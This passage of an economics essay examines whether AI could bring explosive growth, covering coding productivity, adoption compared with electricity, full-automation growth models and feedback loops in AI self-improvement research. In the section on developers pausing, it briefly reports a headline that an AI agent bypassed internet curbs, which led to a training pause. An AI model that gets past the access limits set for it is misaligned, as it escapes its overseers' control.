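Commits rose by 180 percent, but releases, the versions that developers make available to users, rose by only 30 percent. Some of this difference may not be a real loss, because AI can write longer code for the same function and one release can contain more improvements than before. But evidence from app marketplaces also suggests that useful output rose less than the amount of code. New apps became more common in three of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them. Either many of the new apps were poor, or users had not found them yet. These marketplaces exclude software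 that companies build for themselves. This omission may be important, because 32 percent of McKinsey's respondents said their organisation had decided against buying a software product or feature because AI coding tools could build it in-house.

To explain the pattern, Demirer and colleagues model software production as a chain in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two. This number measures how easily one input can replace another, and below 1 the scarcer input limits output. If both inputs carry equal weight, which is a simplification, the output of a stage is:

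Y = (0.5 × X^−3 + 0.5 × H^−3)^(−1/3)

Here X is the work arriving from the previous stage and H is human effort, and both start at 1. Doubling X raises Y by 21 percent. An unlimited supply of X would raise Y by only 26 percent, because people could still check and finish only a limited amount of work.

The calculation holds H fixed, but H can change, as it did at the company He and colleagues studied. Human reviewers there limited output less once AI took over much of the reviewing. The loss between task and product may therefore shrink as AI moves into later stages, provided that automated checks are good enough. A reliable AI reviewer could bring high growth much closer, even though a faster coding model alone would do little.

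### Could AI spread faster than electricity?

Buying AI is easier than electrifying a factory was. A factory owner in 1900 needed wiring, motors and eventually a new building, but an office can subscribe to an AI service over its existing internet connection. By September 2026 more than half of businesses paid for AI, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), although the figure appears to describe customers of Ramp, a corporate card company, rather than all firms. Even the Census figure of about a quarter, less than four years after ChatGPT launched, is far ahead of electric motors, which supplied under 5 percent of factory power nearly two decades after Edison's station opened.

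Falling prices should help too, but firms have responded by using much more AI. Tinkoff and colleagues report that usage has grown faster than unit prices have fallen, and that one in five respondents' organisations limit their use of AI because of running costs. He and colleagues studied a company where monthly spending on one coding tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months. Spending per pull request rose more than tenfold, but only to about $20, which is small next to a programmer's pay. Cost therefore slows some uses of AI, but it does not explain why most firms see so little effect.

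AI agents might also do the integration themselves by cleaning up old records, connecting old software and rewriting procedures. This would shorten the step that delayed the gains from electricity and computers. If it were already happening widely, small firms without technical staff should be catching up, and old systems should benefit about as much as new ones. Neither has happened so far. Small companies in McKinsey's survey made no progress in scaling agents. A study by He and colleagues found that adopting AI raised output by 44 percent in code repositories created since 2022 but by only 12 percent in older ones, a gain that could be due to chance. Both studies ended by June 2026, so they can't rule out that newer agents do better.

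New firms could avoid much of this work by organising themselves around AI from the start, as the new factories of the 1920s did with electric motors. Whole industries would then change as fast as new firms grow and old ones shrink, which usually takes years.

Historical delays give only a rough date for an AI productivity surge. Productivity surged about 40 years after the first power station and 24 years after the microprocessor. If the delay shrank by the same proportion again, it would last about 14 years, and productivity would surge around 2037, counting from ChatGPT's release in 2022. But if the computer delay is counted from the first commercial computers of the early 1950s instead of the microprocessor, it was more than 40 years, no shorter than the delay for electricity.

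### Delay by rule or choice

Some delays come from law. Many countries allow only licensed people to prescribe drugs, certify accounts or approve building plans. AI can prepare the paperwork, but the number of cases still depends on how many a licensed person can responsibly sign. Similarly, a hospital that doesn't know who would be liable for an AI system's wrong diagnosis has good reason to keep a doctor checking every case, and courts may take years to settle the question. Because these rules differ between countries, they are likely to delay fast growth in a strict country more than they delay its first appearance anywhere in the world.

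AI developers can also choose to slow down. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI reported a two-week pause in part of its training that summer and a longer hold on its largest planned training run. In September it again paused training of its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India (*OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). It also shelved a public release planned for October, according to Reuters (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

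How much such pauses delay fast growth depends on what is holding it back. If firms need another ten years to reorganise around systems they can already buy, a six-month pause hardly changes the date, because they can keep reorganising during it. If fast growth requires agents that can do the reorganising themselves, a six-month pause in developing them delays it by about six months. Withholding a finished model from customers has a different effect, because its developer can still use it for research while other firms wait.

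## How growth speeds up when machines replace labour

Earlier technologies mostly made workers more productive. If machines replaced workers altogether, growth could rise far above its usual rate, because people can build machines faster than they can raise and train a workforce. How far it rises depends on what the machines cost, how much they produce and how much of the output people reinvest.

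### Why investment alone runs out

Take the production function Y = A × L^0.7 × K^0.3 again, and suppose that technology (A) and labour (L) stay fixed while people keep investing. Capital then grows each year at the rate

growth of K = s × (Y / K) − d

Here s is the saving rate, the share of output that people invest, and d is depreciation, the share of capital that wears out each year. Suppose, using round numbers for a rich economy, that people invest 25 percent of output, output is a third of the capital stock and 5 percent of capital wears out. Capital grows by 3.3 percent in the first year, but output grows by only 1 percent, because there are no extra workers to use the new machines.

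Output per unit of capital therefore falls every year, which economists call diminishing returns to capital. Replacing worn-out machines takes up a growing share of investment. Growth stops when output equals a fifth of the capital stock, because investing a quarter of output is then just enough to replace the 5 percent of capital that wears out each year. By then capital has doubled, but output is only 24 percent higher than at the start. If people invested half of their income instead, output would end up 68 percent higher than at the start, but growth would still stop.

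Real economies keep growing because technology improves. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, note that rich countries have raised the productivity of labour by about 2 percent a year since the Industrial Revolution. Investment amplifies the effect of better technology, because people invest part of the extra output in capital, which raises output further. If total factor productivity grows at rate g and capital has the exponent α in the production function, output per worker grows at g / (1 − α) in the long run. With α at 0.3, total factor productivity growth of 1.4 percent a year raises output per worker by 2 percent a year.

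Machines have taken over tasks since the Industrial Revolution, yet growth rates and capital's share of income have stayed roughly constant. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* points out that this record conflicts with the prediction that automation raises growth by giving capital more of the work and so raising α. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, attribute automation's limited effect to weak links, the slow or costly tasks that hold back everything that depends on them. Past partial automation therefore gives little reason to expect a large acceleration, and the case for one depends on machines doing all or nearly all of the work.

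### When machines do all the work

Under full automation, machines can do every economically useful task at competitive cost. Twice as many machines then produce twice as much, whether or not the number of workers changes, and the production function becomes

Y = A × K

The letter A now stands for yearly output per unit of capital. If all capital consisted of identical machines, it would be the number of new machines that each one could build in a year, as Trammell and Korinek explain. Output grows at the same rate as capital:

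growth = s × A − d

Because A doesn't fall as capital accumulates, growth no longer fades, but it isn't necessarily fast. With the earlier values, growth is 0.25 × 1/3 − 0.05, or 3.3 percent a year, about the same as world growth today. If people invest half of output and each unit of capital produces 0.6 units a year, growth is 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.05, or 25 percent. The table shows annual growth in percent for other combinations of the investment rate and A, with depreciation at 5 percent.

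| Saving rate | Output 0.33 of capital | Output 0.6 of capital | Output equal to capital | Output 1.4 times capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 percent | 3 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| 35 percent | 7 | 16 | 30 | 44 |
| 50 percent | 12 | 25 | 45 | 65 |

Full automation is therefore not enough by itself to produce 20 percent growth. The saving rate multiplied by output per unit of capital also has to reach 0.25, three times the value in the first example. Either people must invest a much larger share of output, or machines must produce output worth their cost much sooner. Capital that produces a third of its value each year takes three years to do this, and capital that produces 60 percent of its value each year takes 20 months.

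Saving could rise, but probably not enough for growth of 20 to 30 percent a year. Erdil and Besiroglu note that some East Asian countries have saved 40 percent of their income. Automation would also shift income from workers to owners of capital, who tend to save more. But people who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now, and many owners of capital are retired and spending their wealth. Firms also need customers before they will build new factories, and Moll and Imas think this demand is one of five conditions that must all hold for double-digit growth. Even if saving doubled from 25 to 50 percent of income, growth would reach only 12 percent at today's output per unit of capital. Most of the acceleration would have to come from machines that produce more for their cost.

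### Three routes to explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu describe three ways in which AI could bring growth above 30 percent a year.

They consider increasing returns the strongest argument for faster growth. Doubling the number of workers, machines and buildings should double output even if technology stays the same. If some of the new workers do research, technology improves and output more than doubles. Davidson describes a similar feedback loop that may have driven growth until about 1880, in which more output supported more people, whose ideas raised output further. The loop ended when richer families began having fewer children. AI could restore it, because people could use extra output to build more AI workers.

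Another route is rapid growth of the AI workforce, which could raise output even without better technology. Erdil and Besiroglu take this argument seriously but don't strongly endorse the result, because the calculation is heavily simplified. They have least confidence in the third route, a large one-time increase in the level of output from fast automation.

They rank the routes by how well each supports the claim that explosive growth will happen at all. The routes could take effect in a different order. The least certain one, a level effect, could come first because it can begin while people still do many tasks, whereas the full feedback from increasing returns requires machines that can replace most workers and researchers.

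### How cheap an AI worker must be

To estimate how fast an AI workforce could raise output, Erdil and Besiroglu keep the ordinary production function but let L include AI systems that work as well as the average American. They hold technology constant and divide investment between AI workers and other capital. For the United States in 2019, they use output of $20 trillion, capital of $70 trillion and 180 million workers. If an AI worker costs c dollars, growth before depreciation is

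growth = 1,262 × s × c^−0.7

The table applies this formula with a saving rate of 20 percent.

| Cost of an AI worker | Yearly output per dollar of capital | Growth before depreciation (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| $900,000 | $0.09 | 2 |
| $150,000 | $0.30 | 6 |
| $37,500 | $0.79 | 16 |
| $15,000 | $1.51 | 30 |

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that an AI worker would cost $15,000, based on the price of the necessary computing. They assume that AI software will be as efficient as the human brain, which they take to perform about 10^15 calculations a second. If AI workers cost $15,000 each, a dollar of capital, including AI workers, produces $1.51 a year, five times as much as American capital did in 2019. Cheap AI could therefore provide the fast payback that Y = AK requires. If the brain performs ten times as many calculations, an AI worker would cost $150,000, and they agree that explosive growth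 would be unlikely at current prices.

Firms would have reason to use AI workers long before the cost of each fell to $15,000. Trammell and Korinek derive when it becomes profitable to build a machine that can do any human job. With Erdil and Besiroglu's American figures, and ignoring depreciation, this happens when the machine costs about $900,000. It would then earn a worker's pay of about $78,000 a year, the same 8.6 percent return as other capital. But at that price, growth would be only about 2 percent before depreciation. If hardware prices halved every 2.5 years, as Erdil and Besiroglu estimate, the cost would take about 15 years to fall from $900,000 to $15,000. Machines could therefore become able to replace people profitably long before fast growth begins.

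The $15,000 figure also appears too low for this formula, and correcting it would delay fast growth by several years. Erdil and Besiroglu price a leading 2023 chip at $30,000 and its electricity for three years at another $30,000. By their assumptions, that $60,000 buys the work of about 1.6 people for three years, or $37,500 per AI worker. The $15,000 is close to the cost of that worker for one year, but the formula uses it as the price of a worker that never wears out. At $37,500, growth before depreciation is 16 percent, and losing a third of the AI workers each year would more than cancel it. For growth of 30 percent after such losses, the cost would have to fall to about $6,000, which would take six or seven years from 2023 at the same rate of decline.

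Construction delays also slow growth. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that if capital takes a few years to build, growth falls to about 60 percent of the simple estimate. That would reduce growth from 30 percent a year to 18.5 percent, though they consider the effect minor next to the other uncertainties. With an average delay of one year, growth would still be 24 percent. How quickly people can build data centres and power stations could therefore decide whether growth passes 20 percent.

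The calculation leaves out robots. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that an industrial robot for a job such as spot welding costs about $100,000, though mass production could reduce that greatly. It is also unclear what all the extra workers would produce. When a human population doubles, the new people buy much of the additional output. AI workers wouldn't count as consumers in these statistics, so the existing population would have to consume far more per person. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that bringing everyone up to the living standard of a country's richest residents would multiply output many times without new technology. People would still have to want those goods enough to pay for them, and there would have to be enough land and materials to make them.

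### Machines that keep getting cheaper

AI workers would probably keep getting cheaper after firms began to use them. Hanson built this falling cost into an early model of full automation in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001). In the model, output depends on labour with an exponent of 0.25, computers with 0.02 and other capital with 0.5. The model also assumes that general technology improves by 1 percent a year, the human population grows by 1.5 percent a year and computer prices halve every two years.

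While computers are too expensive to replace people, this economy grows by 4.3 percent a year and doubles every 16 years. Once they can do all human work, labour's exponent passes to computers, which then have an exponent of 0.27. Growth becomes

growth = (0.01 + 0.27 × p) / (1 − 0.77)

where p is the yearly rate at which computer prices fall, about 0.35 if they halve every two years. The 0.77 is the combined exponent of computers and other capital, which people can increase by investing. Growth rises to 45 percent, and the economy doubles every 18 months. If some jobs stay exclusively human and labour keeps an exponent of 0.05, it doubles every 27 months.

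Nearly all of the acceleration depends on falling prices. If prices halved every five years, growth would be 21 percent a year. If they halved every ten years, it would be 12 percent, and if they never fell, it would be 4.3 percent, no faster than before automation. The 0.27 figure also applies to everything needed to replace a worker. Computer chips might halve in price every two or three years, but a robot's motors, joints and batteries probably wouldn't, so the part of the cost that goes on robots would fall more slowly.

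Some of Hanson's assumptions lower his growth estimate. In his model, doubling all inputs less than doubles output, and faster growth doesn't speed up technology. But he also assumed that machines never wear out and that firms can build and use them instantly, which raises the estimate. These last two assumptions matter most at high growth rates, because an economy that doubles every 18 months has to add as much capital in that time as it already has.

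In a more detailed version, people have a greater advantage over machines in some jobs than in others. Hanson calculated that machines could go from doing 25 percent of job types to 75 percent in four years. But the calculation assumes that output per person is already growing by 22 percent a year, so it can't explain how growth gets that fast.

Hanson also cited his own 1998 extrapolation of economic history, whose median forecast was that the world economy would begin doubling every one or two years around 2025. It grew by about 3.5 percent that year. This is evidence against predicting when fast growth will start by extrapolating past accelerations. It is only weak evidence about the automation model, because machines still could not do most human jobs in 2025.

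### A large gain before automation is complete

Output could also rise greatly while people still do some of the work. Suppose machines take over all tasks except a share f, and they are so cheap that the supply of automated work is practically unlimited. People and other resources can then concentrate on the remaining tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu's result for the rise in output can be written as

multiple of output = (1 / f)^(1 / (1 − σ))

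where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If people still do a tenth of all tasks and σ is 0.5, output rises 100-fold. Part of the gain comes from the automated tasks no longer limiting output, and part from giving each remaining task ten times as much labour and other resources.

| Elasticity of substitution | Half of tasks remain | A quarter remain | A tenth remain |
|---|---|---|---|
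| 0.25 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 22 |
| 0.33 | 2.8 | 8 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 16 | 100 |

Erdil and Besiroglu think an elasticity below a third is unlikely, because studies of the United States have estimated it at between 0.45 and 0.87. But those studies measured how easily capital replaces labour across the economy, and it may be harder to substitute one task for another. Demirer and colleagues estimated an elasticity of 0.25 for software production, which suggests that the lower rows could be too optimistic.

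Output that grows by 20 percent a year for ten years rises 6.2-fold. By the formula, machines would have to take over about 60 percent of tasks in that decade to achieve this if σ is 0.5, and 75 percent if σ is 0.25. In Epoch AI's *AI and Explosive Growth Redux*, simulated growth can exceed 20 percent a year with only 30 percent of tasks automated, but that is the rate at one moment, which is easier to reach than the same average over a decade.

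Automating office work alone would probably leave growth well below 20 percent a year. *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* estimates that cognitive labour makes up at least 30 percent of GDP and that automating all of it could raise output by about 42 percent, or 3.5 percent a year if it took a decade. With an elasticity of 0.5, the formula above gives a doubling of output, or about 7 percent a year over the same period. Either result would still be a historic acceleration.

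A tenfold rise in output over ten years would average 26 percent a year. If σ is 0.5, it would require automating 68 percent of tasks. If firms automated the same number of tasks each year, growth would speed up, because each task automated would be a larger share of those that still needed people. Output would grow by 15 percent in the first year and 48 percent in the tenth, with growth passing 20 percent in the fifth year and 30 percent in the eighth. Growth would drop sharply when automation stopped.

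This would count as sustained fast growth if "sustained" means several years. Growth would exceed 20 percent a year for six years, and the world would remain ten times as rich afterwards. The growth rate would not rise permanently, but most forecasts of when fast growth will happen don't require that. The same tenfold rise over 25 years would average less than 10 percent a year and wouldn't qualify, so the speed of automation matters as much as its eventual extent.

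The assumption of practically unlimited machine labour is the weakest part of this argument, because someone has to build the machines. If output per unit of capital stays the same, a tenfold rise in output over ten years, or 26 percent a year, requires capital to grow at the same rate. With a saving rate of 25 percent and depreciation of 5 percent, each unit of capital would have to produce 1.24 units of output a year. Rapid automation can produce a large one-time rise in the level of output only if the machines are also cheap to build.

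Trammell and Korinek estimate that the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million AI workers if software were as capable and efficient as the brain. This capacity has doubled roughly every ten months. At that rate, it would take about three and a half years to match the 180 million American workers in Erdil and Besiroglu's calculation. But doubling the workforce would raise output by only about 50 percent if other capital stayed fixed, according to *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics*. For output to grow as fast as the workforce, factories, vehicles and power stations would have to multiply along with the chips.

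### Automating production without automating research

Trammell and Korinek separate the effect of automating production from that of automating research. They find that automating production alone would raise growth dramatically and reduce labour's share of income towards zero, even if technology keeps improving only at its usual pace. This requires machines that can easily replace labour throughout production, build more machines reasonably quickly and continue to attract investment.

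The result also holds if land and other natural resources remain scarce, as long as they account for only a small share of income. Suppose that share is 5 percent and total factor productivity grows by 1 percent a year. Before automation, capital's share is 33 percent and long-run growth is 0.01 / (1 − 0.33), or 1.5 percent. After automation, capital's share is 95 percent and long-run growth is 0.01 / (1 − 0.95), or 20 percent. Growth is faster because each technological improvement leads to more new machines, which in turn increase output further.

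However, the economy might take a very long time to approach that rate. With a saving rate of 25 percent, depreciation of 5 percent and output initially equal to a third of capital, growth starts at only about 4 percent and takes some 80 years to reach 10 percent. Output per unit of capital has to triple before growth settles at 20 percent, and technology that improves by 1 percent a year raises that ratio only slowly. If cheap AI workers had already raised output to 0.8 of capital, growth would start at 15 percent. When fast growth begins therefore depends more on the initial cost and productivity of the machines than on the long-run growth rate.

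Machines might not need to replace labour everywhere for growth to speed up. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy where machines build other machines without human help, while people and machines together produce consumer goods. If capital has an exponent of 0.3 in making consumer goods, 25 percent annual growth in the number of machines raises consumption by about 7 percent a year. The labour share in consumer goods stays constant. They treat this as a special case, but it shows that robot factories could multiply extremely fast while household consumption grows at a single-digit rate.

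Automating research alone has a less certain effect. It would speed up technological progress for a time, but growth might slow again if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster than additional AI researchers can offset. If machines also produce goods and services, even a modest improvement in technology lets the economy build more machines, so automating both research and production could accelerate growth much more than automating either alone.

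## How automated research could make growth accelerate

When machines do all the work, investment can keep an economy growing at a steady rate, but growth keeps speeding up only if technology improves. So far, people have made almost all improvements in technology. If AI did the research too, better technology would lead to more research, which would improve technology further. This feedback loop makes growth accelerate only if the extra research outweighs the rising difficulty of finding new ideas.

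### An equation for new ideas

Economists often describe research with an equation that goes back to a 1995 model by Charles Jones:

dA/dt = A^φ × R^λ

Here A is the level of technology, R is research effort, and dA/dt is how much technology improves in a year. The equation omits a constant that only sets the units.

The exponent φ (phi) describes how past ideas affect the search for new ones. If φ is above zero, past ideas help on balance, as a better microscope helps biologists. If φ is below zero, new ideas become harder to find because earlier researchers have already found the easy ones. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much adding researchers speeds up progress. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. Economists usually assume a lower value, because researchers working at the same time often duplicate each other's work.

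Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology:

growth of A = A^(φ − 1) × R^λ

If φ is 0.5 and research effort stays the same, each doubling of A lowers this growth rate by 29 percent. Steady growth therefore requires research effort to keep rising. If research effort grows at a constant rate n, technology eventually grows at λ × n / (1 − φ).

Research effort might grow in proportion to the level of technology, A, if a fixed stock of computers ran AI researchers and every doubling of software efficiency doubled their number. The growth rate of A would then vary with A^(φ + λ − 1), so it would rise only if φ + λ exceeded 1. With φ at 0.5 and λ at 0.6, the exponent is 0.1 and the growth rate rises by 7 percent each time A doubles. With λ at 0.4, the exponent is −0.1 and the growth rate falls by 7 percent each time. Research effort doubles along with A in both cases, but keeping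 growth steady takes 1.8 times as much research in the first case and 2.4 times as much in the second.

Barely passing this threshold does little to bring fast growth closer. If technology starts out growing by 2 percent a year and φ + λ is 1.1, its growth takes 450 years to reach 20 percent. The same loop works far faster in a field already improving quickly. If software efficiency starts out tripling every year, its growth rate would rise tenfold in about eight years. But software would by then be ten billion times as efficient as at the start, and it would probably reach some physical limit before that.

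### More people, more ideas

A loop of the same form, between population and ideas, may have driven growth until about 1880. Ideas are especially powerful in this loop because any number of people can use the same idea at once, unlike a plough. The human population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million around the year 0, and the next four doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025, *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*).

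Davidson cites some independent evidence that population drove technology. In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer compared five regions that had long been isolated from one another. Their ranking by technology in 1500 exactly matched their ranking by population in 10,000 BCE. An exact match would happen by chance once in 120 times, though five regions is a small sample.

David Roodman, a colleague of Davidson's at Open Philanthropy, fitted a model with this loop to estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE. Its median date for the first year of explosive growth was 2043, with an 80 percent range from 2034 to 2065. Davidson rejects this as a forecast because the model assumes that population still grows when output does, as it did before birth rates fell. The model predicts faster growth since 1960 than the world has had, as one would expect if the loop had broken. It also fails to predict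 the sharp rise in growth around the Industrial Revolution, which suggests that the loop did not fully explain growth even before 1880.

AI that could do everything workers and researchers do might restore the loop. Davidson estimates a more than one in three chance that such AI would bring explosive growth, even after allowing for the objections he considers.

The equation for new ideas can explain why growth at the technological frontier has stayed flat for over a century despite enormous growth in research, without ruling out a later acceleration. The number of researchers has grown roughly exponentially, which produces steady growth in technology when φ is below 1. Davidson gives this type of explanation a probability of about 75 percent. It also implies that growth will slow if population growth slows and AI does not replace researchers, so he considers stagnation as plausible as explosive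 growth.

But the same record shows that returns to research diminish steeply. Suppose research effort grew by 4 percent a year and technology by only 1 percent. Then λ / (1 − φ) would be 0.25. If research effort only kept pace with technology, the loop would need a value above 1 to accelerate. Davidson replies that growth would still accelerate, though slowly at first, if machines replaced workers in production as well as in research. Investment would then keep output growing even if technology stood still, so research effort, growing with output, could grow faster than technology. Each improvement in technology would also raise the growth rate, because machines would produce more new machines.

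Growth may still have stopped accelerating mainly because ideas became harder to find, rather than because birth rates fell. Davidson considered this and found that in several standard models, growth would have kept accelerating through the twentieth century if population had kept rising with output. This finding is only as convincing as the models, because we can't observe what would have happened if birth rates had stayed at preindustrial levels.

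### Feedback between industries

A single equation for the whole economy doesn't show how one kind of research helps another. Better software, for example, helps engineers design computer chips, and better chips let programmers run more experiments. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy as a network of sectors in which research and automation in one sector make research in others more productive.

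Automating research starts two loops in their model. In the technological loop, progress in one sector speeds up research in others, which then speeds up research in the first. In the economic loop, better technology raises output, and people spend part of the extra output on more research. Growth becomes explosive if the loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. "Explosive" here means that the growth rate keeps rising, even if it is below 30 percent.

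An example with two sectors shows why loops that are too weak separately can be strong enough together. Let a be the percentage by which 1 percent better software speeds up yearly software progress, and let e be the same for chips. Let b be the effect of software on chip progress and c the effect of chips on software progress. If a and e are both below 1, neither sector accelerates by itself, but together they do if

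b × c > (1 − a) × (1 − e)

Suppose a is 0.8 and e is 0.5, which makes the right-hand side 0.1. Progress accelerates if b and c are both 0.4, because their product is 0.16, but not if both are 0.3, because their product is then 0.09. A small change in how much the sectors help each other can therefore determine whether progress accelerates. In larger networks, the effects form a matrix, and progress accelerates if its dominant eigenvalue, which measures the combined strength of all the loops, exceeds 1 (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*).

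Davidson, Halperin and colleagues also ran a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. When AI fully automated software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors, the simulated economy reached a singularity within six years. This result held even when AI still couldn't do some tasks, as long as automation advanced fast enough. The 5 percent matters because it lets better software raise output in the rest of the economy, which pays for further research.

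A singularity in such models is a moment when technology would become infinite. Real technology can't become infinite, so the model must stop applying before then, when a resource runs short or a physical limit slows research. The result shows that growth in the model accelerates without limit, and roughly how soon the model must stop applying.

The simulation does not forecast GDP, partly because its six-year path to a singularity starts only after AI has automated all software research. If that happened in 2032, the simulation would imply a singularity by 2038, but it provides no evidence about whether 2032 is the right year. Growth could also stay below 20 percent for most of those six years. Suppose, for illustration, that output growth starts at 3 percent and is inversely proportional to the time left before the singularity. Growth would be only 6 percent after three years and 18 percent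 after five. It would pass 30 percent about seven months before the end, when output would be only about 50 percent higher than at the start. If a shortage of power stations stopped the acceleration after five years, growth would never reach even 20 percent, although the model had predicted a singularity.

### How strong the software loop is

The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than any person could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Under the equation for new ideas, an explosion isn't guaranteed, because each improvement might make the next one so much harder that even the better machine would take longer to make it.

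Researchers often measure the balance with r, the number of times technology doubles each time total past research doubles. In the notation above, r is λ / (1 − φ), which is 1.2 in the first of the two earlier cases and 0.8 in the second. If research effort grows in proportion to technology, progress accelerates when r is above 1.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill apply this test to three ways in which AI could improve AI. They call their work a rough research note, and their probabilities leave out regulation and other delays caused by people.

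| What AI improves | Estimated r | Probability that progress accelerates from this loop alone |
|---|---|---|
| Software | About 1, perhaps slightly more | 50 percent |
| Chip technology | Well above 1 | 65 percent |
| Chip production, using robots | Above 1 | 80 percent |

The estimated probability of acceleration rises to 75 percent if AI improves both software and chip technology, and to 90 percent if it also expands chip production. The loops most likely to accelerate also take the longest to start. An AI system could rewrite software within hours, but robots would have to build factories before the chip production loop could begin.

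The software estimate is uncertain because r differs so much between fields. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists central estimates of 0.83 for computer chess, 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. Only the range for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, is entirely above 1.

Tadepalli also criticises the usual equation for treating research effort as a single total, because that implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than the leading expert. His alternative separates capability, the share of research tasks AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of research a given amount of computing produces on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit progress, while improving capability alone spreads the same AI workforce over more tasks. For progress to accelerate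 with a fixed number of people and chips, both have to improve fast enough.

Tadepalli estimates the return on efficiency by comparing efficiency growth with the growth in research staff at leading AI companies. Efficiency has risen about 2.5-fold a year and staff about 2.4-fold, which gives a return of 1.07, barely above the threshold of 1. The return on capability is 3.45, but this estimate depends on converting METR's task horizons into shares of research work. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every research task up to a certain length and none longer, and that each doubling of that length automates about 60 percent of the work that still needs people. These assumptions would overstate progress if AI remained unable to do some short tasks, such as judging whether an idea is worth pursuing.

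When Tadepalli drew all the inputs at random from plausible ranges, both returns exceeded 1 in 49 percent of cases, but he stresses that this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than learning all the other inputs together. None of the cases in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress led to an explosion, compared with 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth. The model leaves out the computing that researchers need for experiments, which could hold back progress even when AI can do all the thinking.

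Cunningham and colleagues instead estimate how strong the loop is now. They measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines results from many tests. On this scale, doubling the efficiency of AI algorithms adds about 4.5 points. If r is 1, each point has to raise research productivity by 15 percent for the loop to sustain itself, because 4.5 points would then double research productivity. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from AI engineers' reports of their own productivity that each point has added only about 9 percent since coding agents appeared.

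By that estimate, the loop has about 60 percent of the strength it needs. If companies hire more researchers and AI improves as a result, the better AI adds a further 60 percent of the original gain, then 60 percent of that, and so on. The total approaches two and a half times the original gain. Progress is still faster than it would be without AI, but it slows again if companies stop adding people and chips.

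The comparison between 9 and 15 percent depends on uncertain estimates. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency triples every year, but they cite one estimate of a tenfold yearly increase. With all other inputs unchanged, that would lower the threshold from 15 to about 7 percent. Because that is below 9 percent, the loop would already be strong enough. The threshold would be higher if research effort is growing faster than the calculation assumes, because each unit of effort would then be producing less progress. Effort may be growing that fast, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

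The two papers are compatible. Tadepalli asks whether progress would eventually accelerate if AI kept taking over research tasks at recent rates, while Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop can sustain itself today. The loop could be too weak to do so now but become strong enough later, and Cunningham and colleagues think it has been getting stronger.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models AI self-improvement with a number like the reproduction number of an epidemic. If the number is above 1, each improvement leads to larger improvements in later generations of AI. If it is below 1, the effects of each improvement fade. The number can pass 1 before anyone sees progress accelerate. Progress can also be very fast while the number is below 1, for instance because companies are buying more chips, so fast progress is weak evidence that self-improvement is sustaining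 itself.

An acceleration could also be short. Suppose training an AI model has two steps that use equal amounts of computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI eliminated the computing needed for that step, training would become only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect this kind of short acceleration because AI will probably be better at some parts of AI research than at others.

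### What AI developers measure

AI companies have the best information about the loop, but the figures they publish measure only parts of it. Anthropic says its Claude models write 80 percent of its code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. People at Anthropic now struggle to review the code as quickly as Claude writes it. The company calls this an example of Amdahl's law, by which the parts of a process that are not sped up limit how much faster the whole process can become.

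Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure that engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If writing code had taken half of a researcher's time and became eight times as fast, the researcher would finish projects only roughly 1.8 times as fast, because the rest of the work would take as long as before. That is within the 1.4- to 2-fold gain that technical workers reported in a METR survey. Anthropic's own staff have reported a gain of about fourfold. All these productivity estimates are self-reported, and Cunningham and colleagues consider their upward trend more informative than their exact size.

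Anthropic has also tried to measure how much of its research AI leads. According to Tadepalli, the company's researchers sorted the work into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time it took, and rated how far AI had automated it. Anthropic reported in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development that Claude, under human supervision, led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February.

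This is closer than the share of code to the quantity used in the models, but it has serious limits. Anthropic used its own AI models to make the ratings. It published only totals, so Tadepalli couldn't use the individual tasks to estimate how quickly AI was taking over research. People also still spend time supervising the work that Claude leads.

Even if AI really did 26 percent of the work, research would speed up only modestly. Suppose research requires every kind of task in fixed proportions, AI does 26 percent of the work without using any staff time, and staff move to the remaining 74 percent. Research would then be 1.35 times as fast. At 90 percent it would be 10 times as fast, and at 99 percent, 100 times. The rise from under 1 percent to 26 percent in six months is a striking trend, but most of the effect on research speed would come from the last few percent, which may be the hardest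 to automate.

AI systems show similar gaps on tests of research skill. According to Cunningham and colleagues, AI models generally outperform people given 8 to 40 hours on well-defined optimisation problems, but they solve few complex debugging problems. In one study, reviewers rated AI research ideas highly compared with people's ideas. In another, AI systems showed weaknesses in both choosing what to research and carrying it out.

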